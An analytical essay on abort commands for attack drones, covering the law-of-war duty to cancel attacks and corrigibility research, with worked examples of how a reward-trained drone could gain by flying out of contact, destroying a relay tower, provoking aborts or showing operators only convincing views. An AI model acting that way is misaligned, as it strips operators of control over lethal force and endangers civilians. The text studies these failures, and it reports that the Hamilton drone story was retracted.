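For an abort to work, the operator has to see a change at the target, understand it and decide to call off the attack, and the command has to reach the drone in time for it to turn away. Suppose the picture arrives two seconds late, the operator needs three seconds to respond, and the drone needs one second to turn clear. (These figures are invented for illustration and assume no delay on the command itself.) At 100 km/h, the drone covers about 170 metres in those six seconds, so an abort would come too late for any change that happens when the drone is closer than that, even if the link is perfect.

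Jamming makes the deadline for an abort earlier. If a jammer blocks commands over the last 300 metres, the drone can receive nothing for the last 11 seconds of its flight. The operator also needs five seconds to see the change and react, so an abort is only possible if the change happens at least about 16 seconds before impact, when the drone is still some 440 metres away. If the link fails 2,000 metres out, the deadline is 77 seconds before impact.

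Diverting a weapon after launch also requires a safer place for it to explode, which a drone pilot over a town may not have. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, describes a case from a NATO press briefing during the 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. A pilot who had already launched a weapon at an enemy radar noticed a church near the target, so he steered the weapon away and let it explode in the woods.

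### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The main treaty rule is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take. Under paragraph 2(b), "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that one of three things is true:

- the target is not a military objective;
- the target has special protection, as a hospital does;
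- the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks and military radars qualify by their nature and tend to remain military objectives, but other objects qualify only through their use. The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying only civilians again before the strike. Attacking the bus would then be unlawful, even though it looks the same as when it carried soldiers.

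Other parts of Article 57 apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Paragraph 2(b) has no such limit, and Quéguiner reads it as a personal duty on every member of the armed forces who learns something new during the operation. If aircrew find a protective emblem such as a red cross on a building they have orders to destroy, they must hold off, report it and ask for confirmation, and they may not attack unless they receive it.

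A soldier who sees only part of an operation may be in a poor position to judge proportionality. Destroying one bridge may look pointless to a tank driver when the plan is to destroy every bridge on the river. But Quéguiner argues that a driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge can't assume the planners allowed for them. The same reasoning applies to a drone pilot, who often has a better view of the target than anyone else in the chain of command.

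NATO suspended an attack in this way on 14 April 1999. Its planners began to doubt that a convoy they had already attacked several times was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large groups. They held off for more than 20 minutes while a slower aircraft took a closer look, then cancelled all attacks after learning that the convoy included civilian vehicles. As Quéguiner points out, stopping then did not excuse them if they should have had those doubts before the first attack.

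### States outside the Protocol

Russia and Ukraine are parties to Protocol I, but the United States and Israel are not. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law, and it also binds states that have not joined a treaty. Rule 19 of the ICRC's study of customary law, the counterpart of Article 57(2)(b), requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack. According to the ICRC's online casebook, customary rules on the conduct of hostilities parallel those in the Protocol and also apply in civil wars.

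Not every government fully accepts this account. Pocar, an Italian jurist, notes that some major powers have serious reservations about how far the Protocol's principles bind them, and that much of the debate concerns the part that contains Article 57. The American position is somewhere in between. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a 2019 speech by Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel. Ney accepted an obligation to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, but he valued human control only as one useful means to that end. A state that takes this view would find it hard to deny that it must sometimes stop an attack, but it could still argue that the decision to stop doesn't have to be made by a person.

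### Soldiers who surrender or are wounded

A separate rule, in Article 41 of the Protocol and in customary law, protects soldiers who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered or are defenceless from wounds or sickness. A soldier can become protected within seconds.

Recognising the change is hard even for people. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first issued in late 2025, notes that some states, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may look much like one about to shoulder his rifle and fire. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the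 law.

The paper covers only weapons that select their own targets, so it leaves out terminal guidance, where the operator selects the target. The ban on attacking soldiers who have surrendered applies there too. If an operator locks a drone on to a soldier who then drops his rifle, probably only the operator can recognise the gesture as surrender, and an abort is the only way to act on it.

IHL also forbids denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks an army might break this rule by sending out swarms of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or spare the wounded. Kokhanovskyy said of the drones near Bakhmut that "we know everything will be dead", which comes close to what the rule forbids.

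### Does the duty rule out weapons beyond recall?

The argument that the law requires an abort command is that the duty to cancel an attack lasts until the strike, and the facts can change during the flight. An army that launches a weapon nobody can stop has therefore knowingly made it impossible to do what Article 57(2)(b) may require.

The ICRC accepts much of this. It says an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, so the whole flight is part of the attack. It also infers from the duty to cancel that instructions given before an attack are not a sufficient precaution on their own. But it does not conclude that every weapon that cannot be recalled is unlawful. It wants operators to be able to watch an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. Where they cannot, the ICRC wants the weapon to have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a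 backup that switches the weapon off once it no longer serves its military purpose.

A precedent for this dates from 1907, when states agreed rules for naval contact mines. Some of these rules required mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them.

One objection is that a fired shell cannot be recalled either. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, write that the essence of a projectile has been "the inability to suspend and abort the attack after launch" ever since people first threw rocks. Jensen draws the legal conclusion that some attacks, such as launching a missile or firing a field gun, cannot be cancelled once begun. The person responsible must keep checking the target until launch, when the duty to cancel ends.

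The objection defeats the argument in its general form. If launching a weapon beyond recall were always a breach, nearly all artillery would be illegal, and no army accepts that. But a shell is in the air only briefly. If the chance that a target's status changes is r per minute, and stays the same from one minute to the next, the chance of a change during t minutes is

1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

The table uses two invented rates, a higher one that might suit a van on a public road and a lower one that might suit a military radar. The 72 seconds is the time the 2,000-metre run takes in the earlier example, and nine hours is the longest the Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition that finds and attacks radars, can fly.

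| Time without a possible abort | Change at 1% a minute | Change at 0.01% a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Shell, 30 seconds | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Locked-on drone, 72 seconds | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| Loitering munition, 20 minutes | 18% | 0.2% |
| Harpy NG, 9 hours | 99.6% | 5% |

If conditions change at the same rate, 20 minutes of loitering carries about 36 times the risk of a shell's flight. The comparison with artillery is therefore a good justification for letting a drone fly the last minute of its attack without contact, but a very weak one for letting it circle over a road for 20 minutes without contact.

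The type of target can matter more than the length of the flight. As the right-hand column shows, a weapon that loiters for 20 minutes in search of radars carries less risk than a shell fired at a van. This supports the ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, and it explains why few people object to missiles that fly for an hour towards an airfield.

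Real changes are less regular than those in the formula. A road outside a school is much riskier at the end of the school day than at midnight, and whoever plans an attack may know the school's hours.

### What an abort is worth

A change in the target's status is only the first condition for a useful abort. Somebody must also notice the change in time, and the command must get through:

attacks stopped = attacks × chance of a change × chance that somebody notices × chance that the command arrives

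If 1,000 loitering munitions each circle for 20 minutes before attacking, with a 1 per cent chance per minute that the target's status changes, it will change in about 182 of the attacks. If operators notice 60 per cent of the changes and the link works in 30 per cent of those cases (again invented figures), they stop about 33 attacks and the other 149 go ahead despite the change. Even if a shell could have a perfect abort function, it would stop only about 5 attacks in 1,000, because the target's status rarely changes during the shell's short flight. An abort function is therefore worth having on a weapon that stays in the air for a long time, even if it is unreliable.

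The last two factors should not be treated as independent, because a hill between the drone and its operator blocks both the picture and the commands. A jammer beside the target may block only the commands, and then a better camera would not help much. Operators in the example would stop 49 attacks if they noticed 90 per cent of the changes instead of 60, but 98 if they still noticed 60 per cent and the link worked 90 per cent of the time.

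The law also depends on somebody noticing, because the duty arises only when the change "becomes apparent". An army could therefore try to avoid the duty by not looking. The ICRC argues that attackers must keep gathering information up to launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, which closes most of this gap.

### Does a lost link excuse the attacker?

Suppose a jammer cuts the command link, and the operator then watches a family get out of a car beside the target. An operator whose commands cannot reach the drone has not breached the duty to do "everything feasible", for which the ICRC cites the treaty rule and the customary one together. The ICRC defines feasible as what is practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Quéguiner also treats the precautions in Article 57 generally as limited to what is feasible. Article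 57(2)(b) does not contain the word "feasible", although the paragraph before it uses the word twice, but few lawyers would read it so strictly that an operator breaks the law by failing to do the impossible.

Views differ on whether the same excuse covers the commander who chose to launch the drone. One view is that it does, because cancellation was impossible when the need for it arose. Jensen's reading, that the duty to cancel ends at launch for weapons nobody can stop, leads to much the same result. The opposing view is that if the commander could foresee losing the link, the precaution had to come before launch. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify leaving out a precaution that another weapon would have made feasible. If another available weapon would let a person intervene before the strike, the law may require the attacker to use it.

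This second view is stronger, partly because it does not depend on Article 57(2)(b). Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires all feasible precautions in the *choice* of means and methods of attack, and a commander makes that choice before anything has failed. CSIS found that Russian units routinely place jammers around valuable equipment, so a commander who attacks such equipment should expect to lose the link. A commander whose transmitter fails without warning on an unjammed road is much closer to having a real excuse.

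Commentators disagree about how much the rule on choice of weapons requires. Quéguiner quotes Danielle Infeld, who wrote after the 1991 Gulf War that no rule requires an attacker to use the most discriminating weapon, so long as the attack is proportionate. Others object that requiring the most discriminating weapon would hold rich armies to a higher standard than poor ones. Quéguiner replies that what is feasible already depends on what each side has. In his view, states need not buy the most precise weapons, but they must use the ones they own when practically possible.

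On that reading, a unit with a fibre-optic drone available should use it against a van on a busy road within 20 km, because the operator can then still abort the attack. A unit does nothing wrong by not having one. Military considerations also count, so the fibre-optic drone's smaller warhead or the risk that it will lead the enemy to the launch site could justify using a radio-controlled drone instead. On Infeld's reading, the unit may use either drone if the attack is proportionate.

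A commander with no better weapon can still take precautions, such as waiting until the road is empty or choosing a target that is unlikely to change its status. They can also set the drone to abort the attack if it loses contact too far from the target. With a limit of 500 metres, a drone flying at 100 km/h would spend at most 18 seconds out of contact before impact, compared with 72 seconds if it lost contact at 2,000 metres.

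An army can't use jamming as an excuse if its drones cut the link themselves, as the drones near Bakhmut reportedly did, or if they carry no radio. It could still argue that a transmitter would reveal the drone, which is a military consideration, or that the software can cancel the attack on its own.

Jensen accepts that nobody can cancel a missile, but he holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to evidence from outside or from its own sensors. The difference is presumably that an autonomous weapon still has to select a target after launch. He argues that the law requires a particular analysis, but that a human need not carry it out. The ICRC disagrees. It holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, and that a self-deactivation feature does not satisfy the duty on its own. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm,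 found that states seem to agree on a position between the two, in which people may rely on autonomous functions to help them take precautions, but only within limits.

The software may well detect that a truck has driven off, or that the object in view no longer matches its stored image. But a bus that has stopped carrying soldiers still matches the image, so the software could miss that change.

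## How a reward for hits can set a weapon against the abort command

Hills, jammers and slow reactions can all defeat an abort command, and in principle the drone's own software can too. If its training rewarded hits, every abort lowers its score, and it may score best by keeping the abort command from arriving. The best-known illustration is a story that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and then took back.

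### Colonel Hamilton's story

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023. The society's account, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, recounts his story in a few paragraphs near the end.

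As Hamilton told it, the Air Force was training a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final go or no-go. The drone got points for destroying sites, and it killed the operator because each no-go kept it from earning points. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

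DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI* (2023) recounts the headlines about a "killer" drone that soon followed. On 2 June the society added a notice to its report, in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", he added, because the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation.

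The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* points out that Air Force headquarters might not know about an obscure virtual test at Hamilton's base. This matters less because Hamilton did not stand by his story. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), a British fact-check, found no evidence that the events happened and could not trace the thought experiment to its source.

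The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone has behaved. Hamilton's remaining claim is that such an outcome is plausible. That is a claim about incentives, and we can test it with simple arithmetic.

### What an abort costs in points

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Actions that led to more reward become more likely, so training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour maximises the total reward, whether or not the designers intended it. Saying that such a system has a "motive" for a behaviour means only that the behaviour would score higher.

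Suppose a hit earns 10 points and an aborted attack earns 0. The drone always hits unless the operator aborts, which happens in 30 per cent of attacks. (These figures, like all the rewards, costs and percentages below, are illustrative.) The average rewards are:

- drone that receives and obeys aborts: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- drone that no abort can reach: 10

Any way of being unreachable that costs less than 3 points therefore pays. A detour behind a ridge that lowers the hit chance from 100 to 90 per cent costs 1 point, so the drone earns 9 by taking it and 7 by staying in contact. More generally:

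motive to be unreachable = chance of an abort × (reward for a hit − reward for an aborted attack)

If operators abort only 1 per cent of attacks, avoiding the abort command gains the weapon 0.1 points on average, and almost any detour would lose it more than that.

The attack on the tower is harder to explain than the detour. A drone that explodes on impact can destroy the tower or the target, but not both, so it gives up the 10 points for the target if it attacks the tower. Hamilton's drone must have carried several weapons. A group of one-way drones could also gain by attacking the tower if the software adds up the points for the whole group. Ten reachable drones earn 70 points on average. If one of them destroys the tower, for no points, the other nine earn 90. With these numbers, destroying the tower raises the total for any group of four or more.

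Hamilton's story makes sense only under a veto rule, where the drone attacks unless someone tells it to stop. Under a permission rule, where it attacks only after someone tells it to proceed, killing the operator would leave nobody to give the "go" for each strike. An unreachable drone would earn 0 points and a reachable one would earn 7, so the drone would gain 7 points by keeping the link. The War Zone asked a related question, whether the software could rewrite its own requirement for human approval.

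A permission rule doesn't remove the conflict, however. If the operator refuses 30 per cent of requests, a drone that could win approval every time would gain the same 3 points as before. It might win approval by showing the operator only the most convincing views of a target.

### Penalties

The trainers in the story responded to the operator's death by deducting points for it. A penalty of 50 would make that attack worth 10 − 50 = −40, so the best-scoring policy would leave the operator alone. But a reachable drone still earns 7 and an unreachable one 10, so a policy that uses the tower or the ridge to lose contact still scores higher. Designers can also penalize attacks on the tower, and then on any relay drones. They have to anticipate every way of losing contact, because training can produce a policy that uses any one they missed.

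In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues study how to build AI systems that cooperate when people try to correct them or shut them down. They reject penalties as a general solution because the system still has a reason to look for behaviour that the designers' definition of the offence doesn't cover. They compare using a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil.

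The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for the attack when they could have blocked it outright, for instance with a geofence (a software boundary that the drone's weapons may not cross). This is a good objection to the story as Hamilton told it. A geofence that held would have saved both the operator and the tower, because no number of points can make a drone do something it cannot do. But a drone could also lose the abort signal by flying behind a ridge, and an army would not want to forbid such a normal maneuver.

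Trainers can also penalize the disobedience itself. Suppose the software can ignore an abort, and the trainers deduct 20 points for any strike after the drone has received one. Without the penalty, ignoring the order would score 10 and obeying it would score 0. With the penalty, ignoring it scores −10, so the drone obeys. But a drone that never receives an abort never incurs the penalty, so the averages are still 7 for a reachable drone and 10 for an unreachable one.

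In a simulation, the trainers know when the operator sent an abort, even if the drone never received it. They could deduct the 20 points for any strike after an abort was *sent*. An unreachable drone would then average 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, against 7 for a reachable one, so keeping the link would be worth 3 points. This works better than either of the other penalties. But the drone still gets 10 points if the operator never sends the abort, perhaps because the camera angle leaves out the family standing beside the truck, so the designers also have to protect the operator's view.

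### Points for an aborted attack

Designers could instead remove the loss by giving the drone points when an operator aborts its attack. The table keeps the abort rate at 30 per cent and varies the number of points awarded for an abort.

| Points for an aborted attack | Average if reachable | Average if unreachable | What scores better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 | Avoiding aborts |
| 5 | 8.5 | 10 | Avoiding aborts, though by less |
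| 10 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 12 | 10.6 | 10 | Provoking aborts |

A reward of 10 points for an abort makes it no worse for the drone than a hit, so the drone gains nothing by hiding. If the reward is 12, a drone that provokes an abort on every flight earns 12 points per flight, 1.4 more than if it attacked and obeyed any abort command. The surest way to provoke an abort may be to do something alarming, such as turning towards a school. Soares and colleagues warn that a system with too large a reward for shutdown might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press the shutdown button.

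The compensation for an abort doesn't have to be exactly right, because the weapon usually loses some points by avoiding or provoking an abort. If it loses 1 point either way, it gains from neither as long as the compensation is between about 6.7 and 11.4 points. If it loses only 0.1 points, the range narrows to between about 9.7 and 10.1. Soares and colleagues note that in their own model, too, the less an agent loses by manipulation, the more exact the compensation must be.

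The reward for an abort is harder to set for a drone that sometimes misses, because it has to change from moment to moment with the chance of a hit. If a hit earns 10 points and the chance of one is 60 per cent, an attack that nobody aborts earns 6 points on average. An abort should then also earn 6, since a reward of 10 would give the drone a strong incentive to provoke aborts. Suppose the abort reward stays at 6 when the view clears and the chance of a hit rises to 90 per cent. The attack is now worth 9 points, so the drone gains by avoiding an abort. In thick smoke, with a 20 per cent chance, the attack is worth only 2 and the drone gains by provoking one.

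### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed a compensating reward of this kind in 2010 and called the method utility indifference. Utility, like reward, is a number attached to each outcome, and the system acts to maximize its average. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the method aims to give the system no reason to prevent people from pressing a switch that changes its goal, no reason to cause them to press it, and a reason to keep the switch working.

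Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong among them, worked out a version for a simple case. An agent takes an action, people either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent takes a second action. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives its normal utility, N. If somebody does, it receives a shutdown utility, S, which is higher for shutting down than for carrying on, plus a correction f:

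f = (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody presses)

The second part cancels the reward the agent expects from shutting down, and the first replaces it with the reward the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button.

For the drone with a 60 per cent chance of a hit, let S be 1 for turning away and 0 for striking. The expected N is 6, so f = 6 − 1 = 5. After an abort, turning away earns 1 + 5 = 6 and striking earns 0 + 5 = 5, so the drone turns away. Its expected score is 6 whether or not the abort comes, so it has no reason to give up even a fraction of a point just to change the chance of an abort.

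Utility indifference meets two of Arbital's aims in simple cases, but not the third. Suppose a drone can fly along a ridge or through a valley. On the ridge it keeps the link and has a 60 per cent chance of a hit; in the valley it loses the link and has a 61 per cent chance. Without any reward for aborts, the ridge is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 and the valley 6.1. With utility indifference, the ridge is worth 6 and the valley 6.1. This cuts the valley's advantage from 1.9 points to 0.1, but the drone still takes the valley and loses the link.

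Making S very low for a drone that cannot abort wouldn't help, because f would rise by the same amount and cancel the loss. Soares and colleagues prove this in general: an indifferent agent will not accept any loss in its normal task to keep its shutdown working. Such an agent chooses its first action as if a shutdown instruction could not occur, as *Human Control* (2023) explains, so a drone built this way would have no reason to keep its command receiver working.

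Indifference to the abort command may be the most serious of these failures for a weapon in a jammed area, because links there tend to break unless the drone or its operators work to keep them, for instance by having the drone climb to restore the line of sight or take a route around a jammer. An indifferent drone would not destroy the communication tower if doing so reduced its reward, but it also would not climb 50 metres to stay in contact with the tower.

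A stranger failure comes from how the correction is calculated. It depends on how well the agent expects to do if the button isn't pressed, and the agent can raise that figure by arranging for the button to be pressed whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues use a coin toss in which heads is worth 10 and tails 0. The expected value if the button isn't pressed is 5 for an agent that only watches the toss, but 10 for one that builds a small arm to press its own button on tails, because the button then stays unpressed only on heads.

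A drone could do the same with smoke. Suppose a hit scores 10 points, and half the drone's attacks take place in clear air, with a 90 per cent chance of a hit, and half in smoke, with a 30 per cent chance. Its average score is 6. If it behaves so alarmingly in smoke that the operator always aborts, only the clear-air attacks go ahead, and they average 9. The correction then credits the drone with 9 for each aborted attack as well, so its expected score rises from 6 to 9 even though it hits fewer targets. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix this, but they find the neglect of the shutdown mechanism harder to fix.

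It also matters when designers calculate the reward that compensates the system for an abort. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that sets this reward equal to what the system could expect from continuing after it reaches the point where people can shut it down. Suppose a hit is worth 10 points, and operators review each attack while the drone circles at a waypoint, which lowers its chance of a hit from 60 to 50 per cent. At the waypoint, its expected reward is 5 points whether or not they abort, so it has no reason to resist. But its expected reward would have been 6 points if it had skipped the waypoint, so it has a reason to avoid the review.

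### Why some learning rules ignore interruptions

Utility indifference changes what a system is paid. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, look instead at how it learns.

In one example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. Going out therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it out of the rain.

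Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy, so that the robot no longer treats it as a feature of the warehouse. Roughly, a learning system is safely interruptible if it still eventually learns to act as well as it would if it were never going to be interrupted again. Of two standard learning rules, one meets this condition and the other does not.

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table that estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every step they move an estimate towards the reward just received plus the value of the next situation. They calculate that value differently:

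- Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, whether or not the system took it.
- Sarsa uses the action that the system really took, even if an interruption forced it.

In a simple example, a drone can approach its target by an open route or a hidden one. At the end of the open route, striking is worth 10 and turning away is worth 0, and abort commands force the drone to turn away 30 per cent of the time. Q-learning counts only the best action, so it values the open route at 10. Sarsa includes the forced turns in its average, so it values the route at 7. Taking the hidden route reduces the reward by 1 point, but abort commands can't reach the drone there, so both methods value it at 9. The drone trained with Q-learning therefore takes the open route, while the one trained with Sarsa takes the hidden route.

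The Sarsa drone chooses its route using only a table of learned values, which gives the open route a lower value. It has no concept of an operator or a radio, so it has not planned to escape its operator.

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. When an interruption forces an action, the update uses an action drawn from the system's own policy instead of the forced one, and the value of the open route climbs back towards 10. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes clear that engineers can make any policy interruptible, but the interruptions may change what the system learns.

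But Q-learning does not guarantee a safe result. If the simulator ends an aborted attack and records 0 points, the abort becomes part of the simulated world, and Q-learning will also value the open route at 7. To prevent this, the training software has to record the abort as an action that someone imposed on the drone. The proofs also hold only if the system keeps exploring, so the chance that an abort takes effect has to start below 100 per cent and rise towards it during training. Aborts that sometimes fail are harmless in a simulator, but they would be unacceptable with a live warhead.

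The results also do not cover every learning rule. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all methods that search directly for a good policy, without a table of values, can easily be made safe. Policy-gradient methods are one such family. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning systems, classes them as not safely interruptible but says a simple modification sometimes helps.

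For drones, the most important limit of safe interruptibility comes from a definition. In the proofs, the probability of interruption is the chance that the system obeys *after* someone has pressed the button or a signed message has arrived, so an abort that a jammer blocks does not count as an interruption. Safe interruptibility can stop a drone from learning to hide from aborts, but it gives the drone no reason to stay within reach of them. A safely interruptible drone would also take the valley for its extra 1 per cent chance of a hit.

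### Later proposals

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) tries to repair the neglect that Soares and colleagues found. It describes an agent that gains an incentive to protect the part of its reward function that makes it shut down, and to build the same behaviour into any successor. The proof holds under three stated conditions, and the paper also calls for physical safeguards in the agent's construction. Even if all of that holds, protecting the code that responds to an abort command does not protect the radio link that delivers it, so a drone could keep its shutdown code intact and still fly out of range.

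*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) takes another approach, in which the machine knows that its estimate of what is worth doing may be wrong.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) makes the most radical proposal, which is to build AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get useful work from such a system by letting it shut down only after it had done the work. The paper argues that reinforcement learning could produce such systems, that they would lack some dangerous motives, and that if one shut itself down unexpectedly, its developers would learn that it had a dangerous ability. It also argues that the worry that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down can be answered.

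That worry is hardest to dismiss for weapons. An armed drone that gains from being shut down could make its operators do it by threatening something they want to protect. The proposal may suit systems that people can watch closely and that can do little harm before they are shut down, but people can't watch an attack drone that closely, and it can do a lot of harm in that time.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley regards the general problem as more one of engineering than of philosophy, and he divides it into three requirements. An artificial agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The last requirement rules out trivial solutions, such as a drone that never takes off and so never resists an abort. But a drone that meets the last two requirements perfectly can still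 fail the first if jamming cuts its link and it keeps flying.

### What the story assumes

Hamilton's drone does several things that most attack drones cannot. First, it plans ahead, destroying a tower now so that it can destroy missile sites later. Soares and colleagues say that simple agents are easy to program to shut down at the press of a button, and that trouble starts only when an agent is capable enough to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code. This is slightly too reassuring, because the Sarsa example shows that a system with no ability to plan can still learn to take the hidden route if it has flown both routes often enough in training. Planning matters more for destroying the tower, since it could let a drone work out an attack that it had never tried.

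The drone also has some model of the abort, which connects the tower with the operator and the operator with the lost points. A learner needs less than this, but it does need information that differs between places where aborts arrive and places where they don't. Signal strength would provide that information, and the shape of the terrain might too. A policy whose only input is a close-up of the target has little information for telling these places apart.

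The drone must also be able to affect the link. A drone with only terminal guidance can at most come in lower or dive earlier. One with onboard target selection may also choose its route, its height and when it attacks, and a group of such drones has still more options. Militaries have reasons to give software control over more of the attack, but doing so also gives it more ways to lose contact.

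Finally, someone must have trained the drone in conditions where losing contact raised its score. The simulator had to include aborts, a link that could fail, and a score that treated an aborted attack as a loss. For the drone to learn to attack the tower, the simulator also needed a tower that the drone could destroy and a radio that stopped working afterwards. Without aborts in the simulation, the drone earns 10 points for a hit with or without a link, so training gives it no reason to prefer losing contact or keeping it. A finished weapon usually collects no points in combat, but its policy still contains whatever habits the points produced in training.

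If developers have a drone practise obeying aborts in the simulator but score those aborts as failures, they create the 3-point gap that makes hiding worthwhile. They can avoid this gap by leaving aborts out of the training and having separate code turn the drone away when the order arrives, but that code still needs a working link.

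## What a weapon should infer from its operator's silence

Suppose a drone turns away if it receives an abort command, and it hasn't received one so far. The operator may be content with the attack, or may have sent an abort that a jammer blocked. The drone receives no command in either case. Its designers have to decide before launch what it does next, and they can calculate how strongly the silence suggests that no abort was sent.

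### How much silence reveals

Suppose operators want to abort 10 per cent of attacks and always send the command when they do. (These figures are illustrative, as are the payoffs and percentages below unless they come from a published game.) In 1,000 attacks, operators send 100 abort commands. If jamming blocks 5 per cent of messages, 95 of those commands arrive. The drones receive nothing in the other 905 attacks: the 900 that operators want to continue and the 5 in which the abort was blocked. When a drone receives nothing, the chance that its operator wants to abort is therefore 5 in 905, or about 0.6 per cent.

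If jamming blocks 90 per cent of messages, the drones hear nothing in 990 attacks, and operators want to stop 90 of those. The chance is then about 9 per cent, barely lower than before the drone started listening. In general, if a is the share of attacks that operators want to abort and b is the share of messages that jamming blocks,

chance that the operator wants to abort, given silence = ab ÷ (ab + 1 − a)

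Whether to strike also depends on how much harm a wrong strike would do. Suppose a right strike is worth 10 and no strike is worth 0. Striking when the operator is silent is then better on average than not striking only if the harm from a wrong strike, on the same scale, is less than 10 × (chance that the strike is right ÷ chance that it is wrong).

| Messages blocked | Chance that the operator wants to abort, given silence | Striking pays if a wrong strike costs less than |
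|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 1,800 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 180 |
| 90% | 9.1% | 100 |
| 100% | 10% | 90 |

A drone that treats silence on the worst working link the same as silence on the best one will accept mistakes 18 times as harmful as it should.

### A quiet link and a dead one

To use the table, the drone needs a rough estimate of how many messages are being lost. Engineers know this problem from remote sensors that save power by transmitting only when they have something worth reporting. When communication is perfect, the absence of an update is itself information, as *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (2016) points out. *Remote State Estimation with Stochastic Event-triggered Sensor Schedule* (Xu, Mo and Xie, 2018) adds a channel that loses messages. The receiver then can't tell whether the sensor stayed quiet or the message got lost, and a lost message reveals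 nothing about what the sensor measured. *Remote State Estimation over Unreliable Channels with Unreliable Feedback* (2025) assumes an easier case, in which the receiver can tell a lost message from an unsent one.

Whether a drone can detect jamming greatly affects when it should attack. Suppose half of all flights have a clear link, which loses 5 per cent of messages, and half have a jammed one, which loses 90 per cent. A drone that can't detect which link it has must use the average loss rate, 47.5 per cent, and attacks only if the harm from a wrong strike is below about 190. If the harm is 500, it never attacks, although it could on a clear link. With a harm of 150, it attacks on every flight, including the jammed ones, when it should hold off.

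Jamming can also be evidence about the target. Russian units place jammers around valuable equipment, so jamming near the aim point makes it more likely that a tank there is real rather than a decoy. But it doesn't show whether a bus has just pulled up beside the tank.

### The off-switch game

So far the drone obeys an abort because its designers made it do so. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley, examines when a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it. Their machine aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. An abort would give such a machine evidence that the attack was a bad idea, whereas a drone with a fixed reward for hits would only lose points.

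The machine moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its planned action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0. The person is rational and knows what the action is worth, so they allow the action only if it is worth at least 0.

Take a strike that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

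- attacking at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- standing down: 0
- deferring to the operator: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is the best option because the operator allows good strikes and stops bad ones. The paper proves that if the person is rational and informed, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

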